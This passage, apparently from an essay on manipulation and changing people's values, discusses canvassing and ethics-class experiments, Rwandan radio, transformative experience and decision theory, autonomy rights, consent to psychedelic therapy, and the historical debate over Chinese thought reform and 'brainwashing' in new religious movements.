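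Three days and three weeks after the visit, the groups didn't differ in their support for the law. After six weeks, when the survey began to define "transgender", the canvassed voters supported the law more, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted this, because they suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word. They then showed everyone a campaign advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and by three months the advertisement's effect had faded.

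The Miami canvassers did several things at once, so the trial couldn't show which of them mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, reported three further trials, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the most informative trial, which concerned unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers only gave arguments. Others also told a story about an immigrant, asked voters for their own stories and listened without criticising what they said. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the fuller conversations reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months.

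The other two trials concerned transgender people. Canvassers had an effect both when they used only stories from people in a video (0.08 on average) and when they exchanged stories by telephone (0.04). Lowe, who coded the results by his own rules, puts the effects in the later trials at about half those in Miami. Kalla and Broockman's own summary figures show a larger drop. The method therefore seems to work repeatedly, but the Miami result is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

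In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman later distinguished three uses of stories that earlier trials had combined. One was asking a voter to recall a similar experience of his own. Their results support another, "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experience of someone in the other group. This suggests that hearing about another person may have been enough for the Miami voters, even if they had not recalled a time when people had judged them.

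### Why voters resist stories less

Kalla and Broockman explain the effect by how people protect their self-image. Changing one's mind means admitting an error, and many people dislike feeling that someone else has persuaded them. They notice that an argument is meant to persuade and look for a counterargument. A story is harder to argue with, and listeners absorbed in one are less critical. A canvasser who doesn't condemn a voter's view also gives the voter less reason to defend it.

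If this explanation is right, the canvasser may have removed a bias: pride was keeping the voter from considering an immigrant's hardship, and now he can respond to a reason he had been avoiding. But she may instead have lowered his guard, as a manipulator might, so that he missed a good objection he would have found in a more critical state of mind. The trials don't show which happened, because they measure how warmly voters feel afterwards and not which objections occurred to them.

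The method is also fairly open, which counts in its favour if manipulation means hidden influence. The canvasser in Miami names her campaign group and shows the opponents' arguments. But she doesn't explain that campaigners chose the stories and the patient listening in order to lower the voter's resistance.

### Argument in a university class

Arguments may do poorly in door-to-door canvassing because a stranger delivers them in a few minutes to someone who didn't ask for them. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested argument in more favorable conditions. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching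 assistant.

In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52% among the rest. The receipts are useful because students may give the questionnaire answers they think their teachers want, but they have less reason to change what they buy for lunch to please their teachers.

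In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three philosophers had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half of the students were also shown a film with footage from factory farms, similar to the slaughterhouse film in the example of Nadia's friend. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, possibly by more among those who saw the film, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students.

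These results count against the view that argument never changes what people do, but they don't show that argument alone caused the change. Students may have been responding to their classmates' opinions or to a teaching assistant they admired, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it is unclear which part of the teaching worked. The receipts also don't show that students' basic values changed. Rachels's argument begins from the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most students presumably accepted already. Those who changed their minds may have applied a value they already held to facts about farms.

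An experiment in Chennai, India, also suggests that people can talk one another out of prejudice. As Lowe describes it, participants choosing someone to deliver groceries were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than someone else. When they first discussed such decisions with two neighbours, the discrimination disappeared. The neighbours mostly spoke in favour of transgender workers. If they had mostly spoken against them, the discussion might have increased discrimination.

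### Radio in Rwanda

Radio in Rwanda has been used both to promote violence and to discourage it. In 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led a genocide that killed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM urged its listeners to take part. Ten years later, a Dutch organisation began broadcasting a radio drama, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to encourage reconciliation. In the drama, two villages come into conflict over land and favouritism, and some characters form ties with the other village and speak out against violence.

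The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) tested the drama *Musekeweya* in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*. For a year, groups in about a dozen communities listened to either *Musekeweya* or a drama about health. Those who heard *Musekeweya* came to different views about what people around them accepted, for example on intergroup marriage and dissent. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand them to a local official, whereas the *Musekeweya* groups were readier to argue about what to do with them and to manage them together. But the drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs.

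Nobody could ethically run such a trial on RTLM, so *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott, compared Rwandan villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He counted how many people in each were later prosecuted for the genocide, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the participation in the violence. Much of this effect came through militias, and it spread to neighbouring villages without reception.

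The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the station's importance in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). Much of the country couldn't receive RTLM well, killing began in places the signal didn't reach, and many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing. Most of the about 200 convicted perpetrators he interviewed said other men had recruited them face to face. Straus concluded that radio had emboldened some extremists and helped them coordinate, but hadn't caused most of the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 10% is compatible with this, since it leaves 90% to other causes. His figure also assumes that hills affected the killing only through reception, and people who could receive the station didn't necessarily listen to it.

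Neither body of evidence shows that radio gave people new basic values. Paluck's listeners changed their view of what others would accept more than they changed their own beliefs. RTLM made the false factual claim that Tutsi were plotting to kill its audience, and signalled that the authorities approved of murder. A man who joined in the killing may have believed the lie, feared his neighbours or seen a chance to steal. Using Rwanda to prove that the same means can instil either love or hatred would require evidence about listeners' values, but the studies mostly provide evidence about their conduct.

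### Direction and good reasons

In the few trials that compare methods directly, guided conversation works better than contact alone. Lowe reanalysed the canvassing trials and found that talking to a transgender or immigrant canvasser made little difference in itself. He also cites a 12-week programme for Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in which lessons in empathy reduced prejudice more than mixed classes did. The longest follow-ups in the canvassing trials lasted three or four months, so they can't show whether the effects last for years. Effects lasted longer in a study by the economist Andrew Jalil and colleagues, who gave American students a talk on the harm meat does to the climate and to health. The students were still eating less meat three years later. The talk gave them facts, which may have been enough to change a derived value.

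The trials mostly tested whether these methods could promote views their designers favoured, but the methods could also be used to promote opposing views. Kalla and Broockman say that their argument for exchanging stories does not depend on what the stories contain. For example, a canvasser could listen just as patiently while a voter described being robbed, and then tell him about a woman whom an immigrant had attacked.

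Even friendly contact can have effects that its supporters might not want. Reimer and Sengupta, in *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact*, pooled 98 studies covering 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. Those who had more contact with other groups perceived slightly less injustice, and gave slightly less support to collective action and to policies meant to repair past wrongs. The correlations were tiny, between -0.06 and -0.07, and contact may not be the cause. If contact does cause the change, observers will disagree about whether it leads people to accept unfair treatment or corrects exaggerated grievances. Settling that disagreement requires knowing how unjustly society treats the group, which the correlations don't measure.

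Better experiments could show more about what people respond to. A week after the conversation, researchers could tell half the voters that the canvasser had invented the immigrant's story. If those voters kept all their new sympathy, the story's truth had made no difference to them. Researchers could also show some voters an attractive face with the story and others a plain one. If only the attractive face moved voters who think looks are irrelevant, those voters would have a reason, by their own standards, to distrust the change. But neither experiment would test whether a real immigrant's hardship is a reason to help him, so a voter who had come to think it is and a neighbour who had not could accept every result and still disagree.

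## Transformative experience and the choice to change one's values

The voters in the canvassing trials hadn't asked anyone to change their attitudes. But people sometimes choose an experience that they expect to change what they care about, such as having a child or entering a monastery. If a person agrees to such a change in advance, or is glad of it afterwards, that is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody exploited her. She agrees without knowing what the change will be like, and she later judges it by the values it gave her.

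### What Paul means by a transformative experience

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two effects an experience can have. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a pungent fruit. Someone who has never tasted it cannot learn from a description what it tastes like or whether she will love it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences, values or goals, and trying a new fruit rarely does that. Paul calls an experience transformative when it has both effects.

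Paul opens the book with an offer to become a vampire. A vegan who enjoys sunbathing can't tell what it would be like to drink blood and avoid daylight. Once she is a vampire, she may find her old diet and hobby repulsive, so her present tastes are a poor guide to whether she would like that life. Parenthood is Paul's main example of an ordinary transformative experience. Looking after nieces and nephews doesn't show someone what it is like to have her own child, and having one often reorders her other priorities.

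Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may have gone through the transformation earlier. Kind argues that imagination comes in degrees, so someone with enough of it could imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. These objections suggest that an experience may be transformative for one person and not for another. They are weakest for extreme changes, such as gaining a new sense.

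Statistics about other people's experiences are of limited help in predicting one's own. Moss imagines a case in which half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of calling it miraculous is one half. Someone thinking of joining a strict community has the same difficulty with its members' reports, because she may not know whether she resembles the members who flourished there.

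### Why expected utility gives no answer

Under standard decision theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total, called the expected utility. This method can handle uncertainty about what will happen, but it requires the values as inputs.

Suppose Nadia, who eats meat without thinking about it, can spend a year working at an animal sanctuary. She knows that people who do this come to put animals at the centre of their lives. The table shows her ratings out of 10 before and after the year.

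| | Nadia's rating now | Nadia's rating after the year |
|---|---|---|
| A life centred on animals | 2 | 9 |
| Her present life | 6 | 1 |

Nadia should stay at home according to her present ratings, because 6 is more than 2, but she should go according to her later ratings, because 9 is more than 1. Decision theory doesn't determine which column she should use. This difficulty isn't one of probability, since here she is certain what each choice will lead to.

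Her present rating of 2 is also little better than a guess, since she has never lived that way. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes the model as missing the value a person would normally assign to having the experience. Nadia could use the ratings of former volunteers instead. Paul thinks that someone who settles a central question about her own life this way gives up choosing for herself. That will trouble people who want such decisions to express their own values, but it doesn't show that the volunteers' ratings are wrong.

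Nadia may also doubt that the later ratings are hers in the sense that matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will end his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Someone who sees her future self this way has no self-interested reason to care how contented that self will be.

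### Revelation, weighting and aspiration

Paul proposes that Nadia ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, rather than guess how good it would be. She can rationally go if she values that discovery, or "revelation", more than carrying on as she is, and rationally stay if she doesn't.

This proposal doesn't help Nadia choose between two transformations. Suppose she could spend the year either at the sanctuary or with herders who would teach her to regard pity for animals as childish. Both would reveal something new. Agnes Callard objects that if revelation is valuable for its own sake, nothing explains why one revelation should be worth more than another. The proposal also fits badly when a choice affects someone else, since wanting to find out who one will become seems a poor reason to have a child.

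Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), keeps decision theory but includes the ratings of a person's past, present and future selves, each with a weight. In a simplified version with two selves, let *w* be the weight Nadia gives to her later self and 1 − *w* the weight of her present self. The value of going is then

2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 2 + 7*w*.

If she stays, she keeps her present values, so the value of staying is 6. Going is better only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, going scores 5.5, so she should stay. If she weights the selves by how long each will last, and expects forty years with her new values after ten adult years with her old ones, *w* is 0.8. Going then scores 7.6, so she should go.

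Pettigrew's method can also account for doubt about whether she will change. Suppose her values might stay the same after the year, so that she still rates a life among animals 2. With *w* at 0.8, she should go only if the chance of changing is above about 71%. So she has reason to find out how many earlier volunteers changed, even if she can't learn from their enthusiasm what the life would be like for her.

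The calculation assumes that a 9 from one self indicates more satisfaction than a 6 from the other. If the year just makes Nadia more effusive, her later 9 may reflect no more satisfaction than her present 6, in which case going would score only 5.2. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the two scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether such comparisons succeed as an open question. Paul also objected in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance. His formula also doesn't specify the weight, which can decide the result.

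In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard denies that people usually leap from one set of values to another. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what a connoisseur tastes, but she has a vague idea that there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls her reason for attending a tasting "proleptic", or provisional, because it points to a good that she expects to understand better later. By the same reasoning, Nadia should go to the sanctuary if she already suspects that she is missing something about animals and wants to learn to see it. Without that suspicion, she lacks this kind of reason to go.

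Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work Paul drew on, doubts that people can make such choices rationally, but thinks they can act reasonably by keeping the break with their old lives small and leaving a way back. Nadia, for example, could volunteer on Sundays before giving up her job. But a recruiter can also draw her in by small steps if he never tells her where they lead.

Aspiration helps to distinguish some forms of influence. A teacher who helps Nadia acquire a value she already aspires to is working with her, but if she went to the isolating retreat only for a rest, its hosts change her without any such effort on her part. A recruit to a cruel movement can also aspire, however. He may sense that its members have a kind of strength and spend years trying to acquire it. Callard's account explains how it can be rational for him to begin, but we need a further standard to say that he has learned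 to value the wrong thing.

### Consent before and approval after

If Paul is right, nobody can give fully informed consent to a transformative change of values, but partly informed consent still matters. Suppose the retreat's hosts tell Nadia that she will sleep little, that everyone there opposes eating meat and that most guests go home agreeing with them. She still can't know what it will be like to agree, but she knows much more than a guest who thought she had booked a yoga holiday. Lying to her about the plan would be wrong whether the hosts wanted her to start caring about animals or to stop.

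Approval afterwards has a different weakness, since the experience may itself produce the approval. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that it can be rational to look inside a mystery box solely because everyone who has looked had a good experience, even though nobody can describe it. But if the box worked by making people value whatever they saw inside, their reports would be just as favourable and would no longer show that the contents were worth seeing.

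A successful change of basic values works somewhat like this second box. Someone who has come to think that cruelty to animals is wrong will normally be glad that she now thinks so, and someone who has come to regard pity as weakness will normally be glad to be rid of it. We can call such a change self-approving, because the new value is itself the reason for approving of the change.

A person's approval of their new values is evidence of improvement only if such approval is more common after good changes than after bad ones. If 95% of people whose values improve are glad of the change, and so are 95% of people whose values get worse, then learning that Nadia is glad does not change the odds that her values improved. To find out whether approval is more common after good changes, we would already have to know which changes were good.

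Regret is often more informative than approval. If Nadia comes home indifferent to animals but horrified at having lost a friend, she is judging by a value that the retreat did not change. Alternatively, she might be glad that she now cares about pigs but still resent the hosts for keeping her awake. She would then be judging the result separately from the method, although a thorough enough process could teach her to approve of both.

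The same problem affects Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's defense of nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew argues that when a nudge transforms someone, it isn't enough to consult the later self. If the later self's approval were enough, an influence would be justified whenever it changed a person's values so much that she came to approve of it.

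### Arneson's pill

A thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson shows why later satisfaction is also not enough. He imagines that he is married to Sam, devoted to particular friends and relatives, and keen on philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would immediately replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Because these are easy to get, he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime if he took the pill.

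*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* uses a version of the case in which the pill makes Arneson an obsessive reader of science. This removes the suspicion that readers object to the pill only because they look down on television. Arneson would be very happy without the pill and even happier with it, and he has no false beliefs about his new life. If satisfaction is all that matters for his welfare, the pill is good for him, however much he hates the thought of leaving Sam. The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for him if he prefers to honour his attachments.

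Arneson's desire to do nothing but read will exist only if he takes the pill, so declining it frustrates no future desire of his. His case therefore differs from the common one in which people neglect what they will want later. A young man who saves nothing for his old age is wrong about his interests, even if he doesn't care now, because he will grow old and need money whether or not he saves.

The post therefore favors a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy them. On that view, turning contented husbands into happy readers does not make up for the attachments they lose. Another response is that the two lives are too different to compare. This gives no reason to protect Arneson from the pill, and he wrote that on this second view we should be neither glad nor sad if a friend swallowed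 such a pill by accident.

A strict preference-affecting view would also count against many welcome changes. If Nadia's new concern for animals can't count in favor of acquiring it, the only consideration left may be the loss to her present tastes. The post mentions a compromise in which large gains in satisfaction can justify the loss of old attachments, but objects that this still imposes too much on people. The argument also concerns only what is best for the person who changes. A slaveholder might refuse a pill that would make him care about the people he enslaves. Refusing might suit his attachments, but those people would have strong reason to wish he had taken it.

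### Akhlaghi's right to revelatory autonomy

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when other people may try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In his examples, Jack wants to prevent his childhood sweetheart Jill from taking up a university scholarship, Shireen wants to keep her friend Siavash from leaving a well-paid job to teach, and Charlie wants to talk his brother Adam out of becoming a parent.

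Akhlaghi proposes that Adam has a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", which means deciding for himself whether to find out who he will become, and that other people have a corresponding duty not to interfere. Akhlaghi rejects the view that Charlie may step in if parenthood would be bad for Adam, because Charlie can't know how Adam would experience it, even if Charlie has children himself. Appeals to Adam's best interests or expected utility have the same problem, and they also leave open whether the interests of the present or the future Adam count.

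The duty gives way to stronger moral considerations, so one may stop someone who wants to go on a killing spree to see how it would change him. The duty is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so talking someone out of university needs a much better justification than talking him out of his first cheeseburger.

Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as a form of interference, along with manipulation, coercion and force. He grants that a persuader respects the other person's ability to reason, but thinks she may still fail to respect his authorship of his own life. In a University of Cambridge statement, he objects to people who offer arguments as if they had privileged knowledge of what an experience would be like for someone else. Giving factual information to someone who asks for it can be justified. Christ's College, Cambridge, adds that Akhlaghi does not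 claim people should make transformative choices entirely alone.

Suppose Nadia knows what the retreat involves and wants to go. On his view, her brother interferes with her revelatory autonomy if he tries to argue her out of it, so he needs a strong enough reason. The hosts don't violate the duty not to interfere merely by welcoming her, because they aren't preventing a transformative choice. To object to the hosts, one would have to show that they misled her about what she was choosing or stopped her from leaving.

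The examples may also be convincing partly because readers approve of parenthood, teaching and university. If Siavash were leaving a school to sell cigarettes, fewer people would think that Shireen should keep her arguments to herself. A defender of the right can say that it still exists in that case but is outweighed by the harm of smoking. But then whether Shireen may try to persuade him depends largely on how bad his choice is, as it would if there were no such right.

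Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, argue that Akhlaghi's proposed right faces the same problem of knowledge that led him to reject other answers. In his own example, friends may stop a person who wants to injure himself, to protect him from gratuitous harm, but this requires them to judge what would be bad for him. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald also find the right too broad, because it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices, and too narrow, because its grounds would equally protect many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They nevertheless agree that attempts to influence other people's transformative choices, even by argument, are justified much less often than we tend to assume.

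### Whether outside influence deserves extra suspicion

This caution rests on a widespread belief that a change is more suspect when it comes from another person than when it comes from within. Thomas Hill's 1973 example of the Deferential Wife has helped make this belief persuasive. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, moves house for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. Hill thinks she lacks self-respect. George Tsai worries that even reasoning with someone from her existing aims may leave her less able to see her decision as her own.

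The case for such heightened scrutiny depends on separating inner from outer sources, which is hard to do. Jill's wish to go to university may feel like her own, but she probably absorbed it from parents, teachers and films. People often absorb what they call their core values slowly and early in life, whereas Jill is old enough to notice that Jack's plea is influencing her. In an unjust society, the values a person absorbed as a child may be worse than those a new friend offers her.

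Friends and lovers change one another partly by trying to be people the other can understand and like, and someone determined to guard against such influence would miss much of what makes friendship worthwhile. The Deferential Wife may suffer from having too few influences rather than too many. If she had joined a feminist discussion group in the 1970s, new friends might have changed her deeply and helped her to leave. On this view, she should ask whether her husband is a good influence and whether she enjoys his company, rather than whether a change comes from her true self, and critics should likewise judge the change itself rather than its origin.

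This is a strong argument against treating outside influence as suspect just for being external. It doesn't follow that only the result matters. A week without sleep impairs Nadia's judgment whether her hosts keep her awake or insomnia does, so one can object to the lack of sleep regardless of its source. If only the result counted, the dispute about the retreat would also depend once again on whether animals matter. Tests of how a change came about are meant to avoid this without relying on a distinction between internal and external influence.

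### Silver's right to stay the same

While Akhlaghi protects people who want to change, Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a right to refuse. He imagines a variation on the film *The Terminator* in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must have a child, because her son will save humanity. Perhaps she ought to agree, but Silver thinks the demand would still wrong her, because it would require her to become a different sort of person. He would say something similar about parents who force a seventeen-year-old to start university a year early, even if the boy would end up happier.

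Silver calls this "self-affirmative autonomy" and bases it on self-authorship. A person who has made herself who she is through her own decisions may affirm the result without having to show that her life is especially good. This helps explain what is wrong with forcing Arneson to take the pill. It applies equally to hosts who want Nadia to pity animals and hosts who want her to stop. But Silver accepts that people who are not yet autonomous may lack this protection, so it largely doesn't cover children's first values.

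People can also forfeit the right to refuse to change. A bully can't demand to stay as he is, because his way of living violates other people's rights. The same would hold for the slaveholder. If animals have rights, it might hold for Nadia too, and then her friend would not wrong her by pressing her to reconsider. So people who disagree about which ways of living violate rights will also disagree about who may refuse to change.

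Silver suggests that the right also bears on how much morality can demand. Someone who gives away most of her income or chooses her career for the good it does may become a different person, and so lose more than money or comfort. He doesn't conclude that she may refuse. Perhaps morality requires her to give up the right, but then it demands more of her than a calculation of her future welfare would show.

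### Consent to psychedelic therapy

Doctors who give patients psychedelic drugs face these questions. Researchers have tested psilocybin, the active substance in some mushrooms, together with psychotherapy for depression, anxiety in cancer patients and addiction to tobacco. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that the treatment can be transformative in Paul's sense. Patients report losing the boundary between themselves and the world, an experience they struggle to describe. Some later revise their priorities, and at least one study recorded a lasting change to a vegetarian diet. In a trial for smokers, participants who had quit often rated quitting among the least important effects of the treatment.

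Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants reported a change in their values that they considered good, and 5% reported a change for the worse. But participants who welcomed a change may have been judging it by their new values. A change that leads people to approve of it would produce the same reports, which a doctor should consider before quoting the 18% as a benefit.

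Informed consent has two functions, and Jacobs thinks the treatment affects them differently. Consent gives a doctor permission to do what would otherwise violate the patient's rights, and a careful explanation of the risks, including the risk of changed values, can probably secure that permission. Consent is also supposed to help a patient choose what suits her own values, but Jacobs thinks it can't do this when she doesn't know what the experience will be like or which values she will have afterwards. Ordinary medical uncertainty is different, because a patient told that an operation carries a 10% risk of infertility can usually judge how much infertility would matter to her.

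The BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) resists a similar argument about abortion. Joona Räsänen had suggested that consent to abortion may be less stable than people assume, because a woman can't fully grasp in advance what it will come to mean to her. The paper argues that the law already accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery despite deep unpredictability, and that there is no reason to single out abortion. This is persuasive about legal permission, but patients may still sometimes authorise a change without being able to tell whether it suits them.

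Permission for a treatment also has limits. Jacobs points out that a patient who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to let the surgeon remove an infected appendix he happens to find. Researchers suspect that psychedelics make the mind unusually open to change, and that the direction of the change depends partly on the setting. So a patient who agrees to take psilocybin for depression, even knowing it may alter her values, hasn't agreed to let her therapist use the session to win her over to his politics or diet.

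## Religious and political conversion and the dispute over brainwashing

Religious and political groups, unlike a doctor treating depression, often set out to change people's values, and many say so openly. Some have used isolation, exhaustion and group pressure, which their critics call brainwashing. Psychologists and sociologists have argued since the 1970s about whether that word describes a distinct process or only expresses disapproval of what people have come to believe.

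### James on conversion

The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic description of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). His typical convert is at first divided, unhappy and conscious of being in the wrong, and gradually or suddenly becomes unified, happy and sure of being in the right. James pictured each mind as having a centre, the group of ideas a person habitually acts from, and a margin of ideas that seldom motivate them. In a religious conversion, religious ideas move from the margin to the centre. This shift is close to a change of basic values, though converts usually acquire new factual beliefs too, such as the belief that God answers prayers.

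One of James's cases is S. H. Hadley, a homeless drunkard who prayed at a New York mission, reported that he never wanted whiskey again, and devoted himself to rescuing other drinkers. James distinguished conversions that people work towards from those in which they stop trying and surrender, as Hadley did. James suspected that a sudden conversion often develops unnoticed for some time beforehand. If so, a convert may have had reasons for changing that she can't report, which fits Bernard Williams's remark that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from conversion.

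James's description of conversion covers losing faith as well as gaining it. He treats the French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy, who lost his Christian faith in a single night of reflection, as a case of the same kind of change. The description also covers converts whom other people have influenced heavily. James knew that revival preachers worked on the emotions of crowds, and he quoted the theologian Jonathan Edwards's observation that an accepted pattern of conversion shapes how people understand their own experience, often without their noticing.

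James proposed to judge conversions by their fruits and not by their roots. That works well for Hadley, since almost everyone agrees that his sobriety was a good result. It works less well for a convert who leaves her family to sell flowers for a prophet, because she and her parents disagree about whether the result is good. Her parents may say that the fault lies in how she came to want such a life, and to support that they have to examine the roots.

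### Thought reform in China

The word "brainwashing" translates the Chinese phrase *hsi nao*, "wash brain". Kent and Lindquist, in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, trace its first appearance in the West to Edward Hunter, a journalist who also worked for the CIA. The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing*, calls it a colloquial term for the Chinese Communists' efforts to coerce non-believers into accepting their doctrine or commands. He notes that people also use it for any technique of manipulating someone against his desire, will or knowledge. This wider use covers very different complaints. A prisoner in chains knows what his captors want and resists it, whereas a deceived recruit may join a group willingly because she doesn't know what she is joining.

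The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1989), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, a book that first appeared in 1961, drew on interviews he had conducted in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had left Communist China. Many of the Westerners had spent years in prison. He divided what happened to them into twelve steps, which ran roughly as follows:

1. Guards put the new prisoner in a cell with others who are further along in their reform. Interrogators and cellmates take turns accusing him, so he hardly sleeps.
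2. They demand a confession and make him inform on friends and colleagues, which leaves him feeling that he has betrayed everyone he knew.
3. When he is close to collapse, the officials suddenly become kind. They let him rest and hint at what sort of confession would help him.
4. For months or years, he studies Communist texts with his cellmates, and they criticise one another's attitudes. He learns to redescribe his past from "the people's standpoint", so that gossip with a diplomat becomes spying.
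5. He writes a final confession, and the government releases and expels him.

Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied American civilians who had been through Chinese prisons and gave a similar explanation in three stages. The captors first "unfreeze" a prisoner by removing everything that supports his view of himself. He then changes by identifying with cellmates who already hold the new outlook. Finally, this outlook "refreezes" as the people around him confirm it.

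The Chinese used milder methods on the soldiers they captured in the Korean War. According to Global Dashboard, they encouraged a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to read it to other prisoners or on the radio. It quotes Schein's finding that most prisoners collaborated at some time by doing things that seemed trivial to them. But collaborating seldom made prisoners loyal to the Communists. After the war, more than 4,000 American prisoners went home and 21 chose to stay.

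The civilians' changes mostly didn't last either. Zablocki (2005) quotes his critic, the psychologist Dick Anthony, who counted two of Lifton's 40 subjects and one or two of Schein's 15 who came out sympathetic to Communism, and none who became a Communist. Lifton sorted the Westerners he met on their release into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. When he visited some of them a few years later, most had grown more critical of their captors, though many still struggled with guilt and fear. One exception, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was in Europe and still defending the Chinese Communists.

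These figures probably understate how well thought reform worked. Lifton's Chinese subjects had left for Hong Kong, and anyone fully converted by the programme had little reason to leave. Some of these subjects also changed their outlook easily. Lifton (1968) later recalled that Chinese intellectuals had passed through one combination of belief and feeling after another and could readily abandon each. If a government gets such a person to adopt its values, he may hold them only until his outlook changes again.

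Even so, the prisons are a poor example of exploiting basic values. The prisoners confessed mainly because other people hurt and frightened them. This coercion was a grave wrong, but it didn't change most prisoners' values for long, since they gave up the confession's view of their lives once it stopped. Kent and Lindquist quote Lifton's observation that Chinese Communists regarded the process as morally uplifting and even therapeutic. If so, some of the officials resemble the sincere fanatics who don't count as manipulators on Noggle's account.

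### The new religions and the recruitment figures

In the 1970s, thousands of young Americans and Europeans joined unfamiliar religious groups, and many of their parents concluded that the groups had brainwashed them. The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea in 1954, attracted the most suspicion, and the public called its members Moonies. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes how converts gave up promising careers to raise money on the street and married people they had met only hours before.

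These groups didn't imprison recruits, so anyone who accused them of brainwashing had to explain how it could work without force. In *Deception, Dependency, and Dread*, Langone points out that Lifton had also studied thought reform in Chinese universities, where it didn't require physical exhaustion. In his view, cults resemble the universities more than the prison camps, and because they lack a state's power, they rely on deception and on what they already have in common with a recruit.

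Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, describes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) how she tested the accusation. She lived in the church's centres, interviewed members for at least eight hours each, and tracked over 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979. About 90% didn't join. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of the book in which Barker published her results, reports that only 4% were full-time members two years later.

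The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found something similar in the United States a year or so earlier. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he followed people through a 21-day sequence of Unification workshops. After the first two days, 71% left, and 9% eventually joined.

Barker concluded that the Unification Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions* (Richardson, 1993) draws on the same kind of evidence. The church probably never had more than 10,000 American members, and a technique as powerful as its critics feared should have produced a much larger church. Many converts had also looked for a new way of life and tried more than one group. Barker adds that many recruits simply liked the church's religious teaching, an attraction that outsiders often overlook.

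Defenders of the brainwashing thesis think it remarkable that nearly 4% of the people who came to a short workshop gave their lives to the church. At the American evangelist Billy Graham's mass meetings, only about 1% of the audience answered his call to come forward, and they then went home to their jobs and families. The defenders add that nobody claims the techniques work on everyone, and that they can work on some people even if they fail on most.

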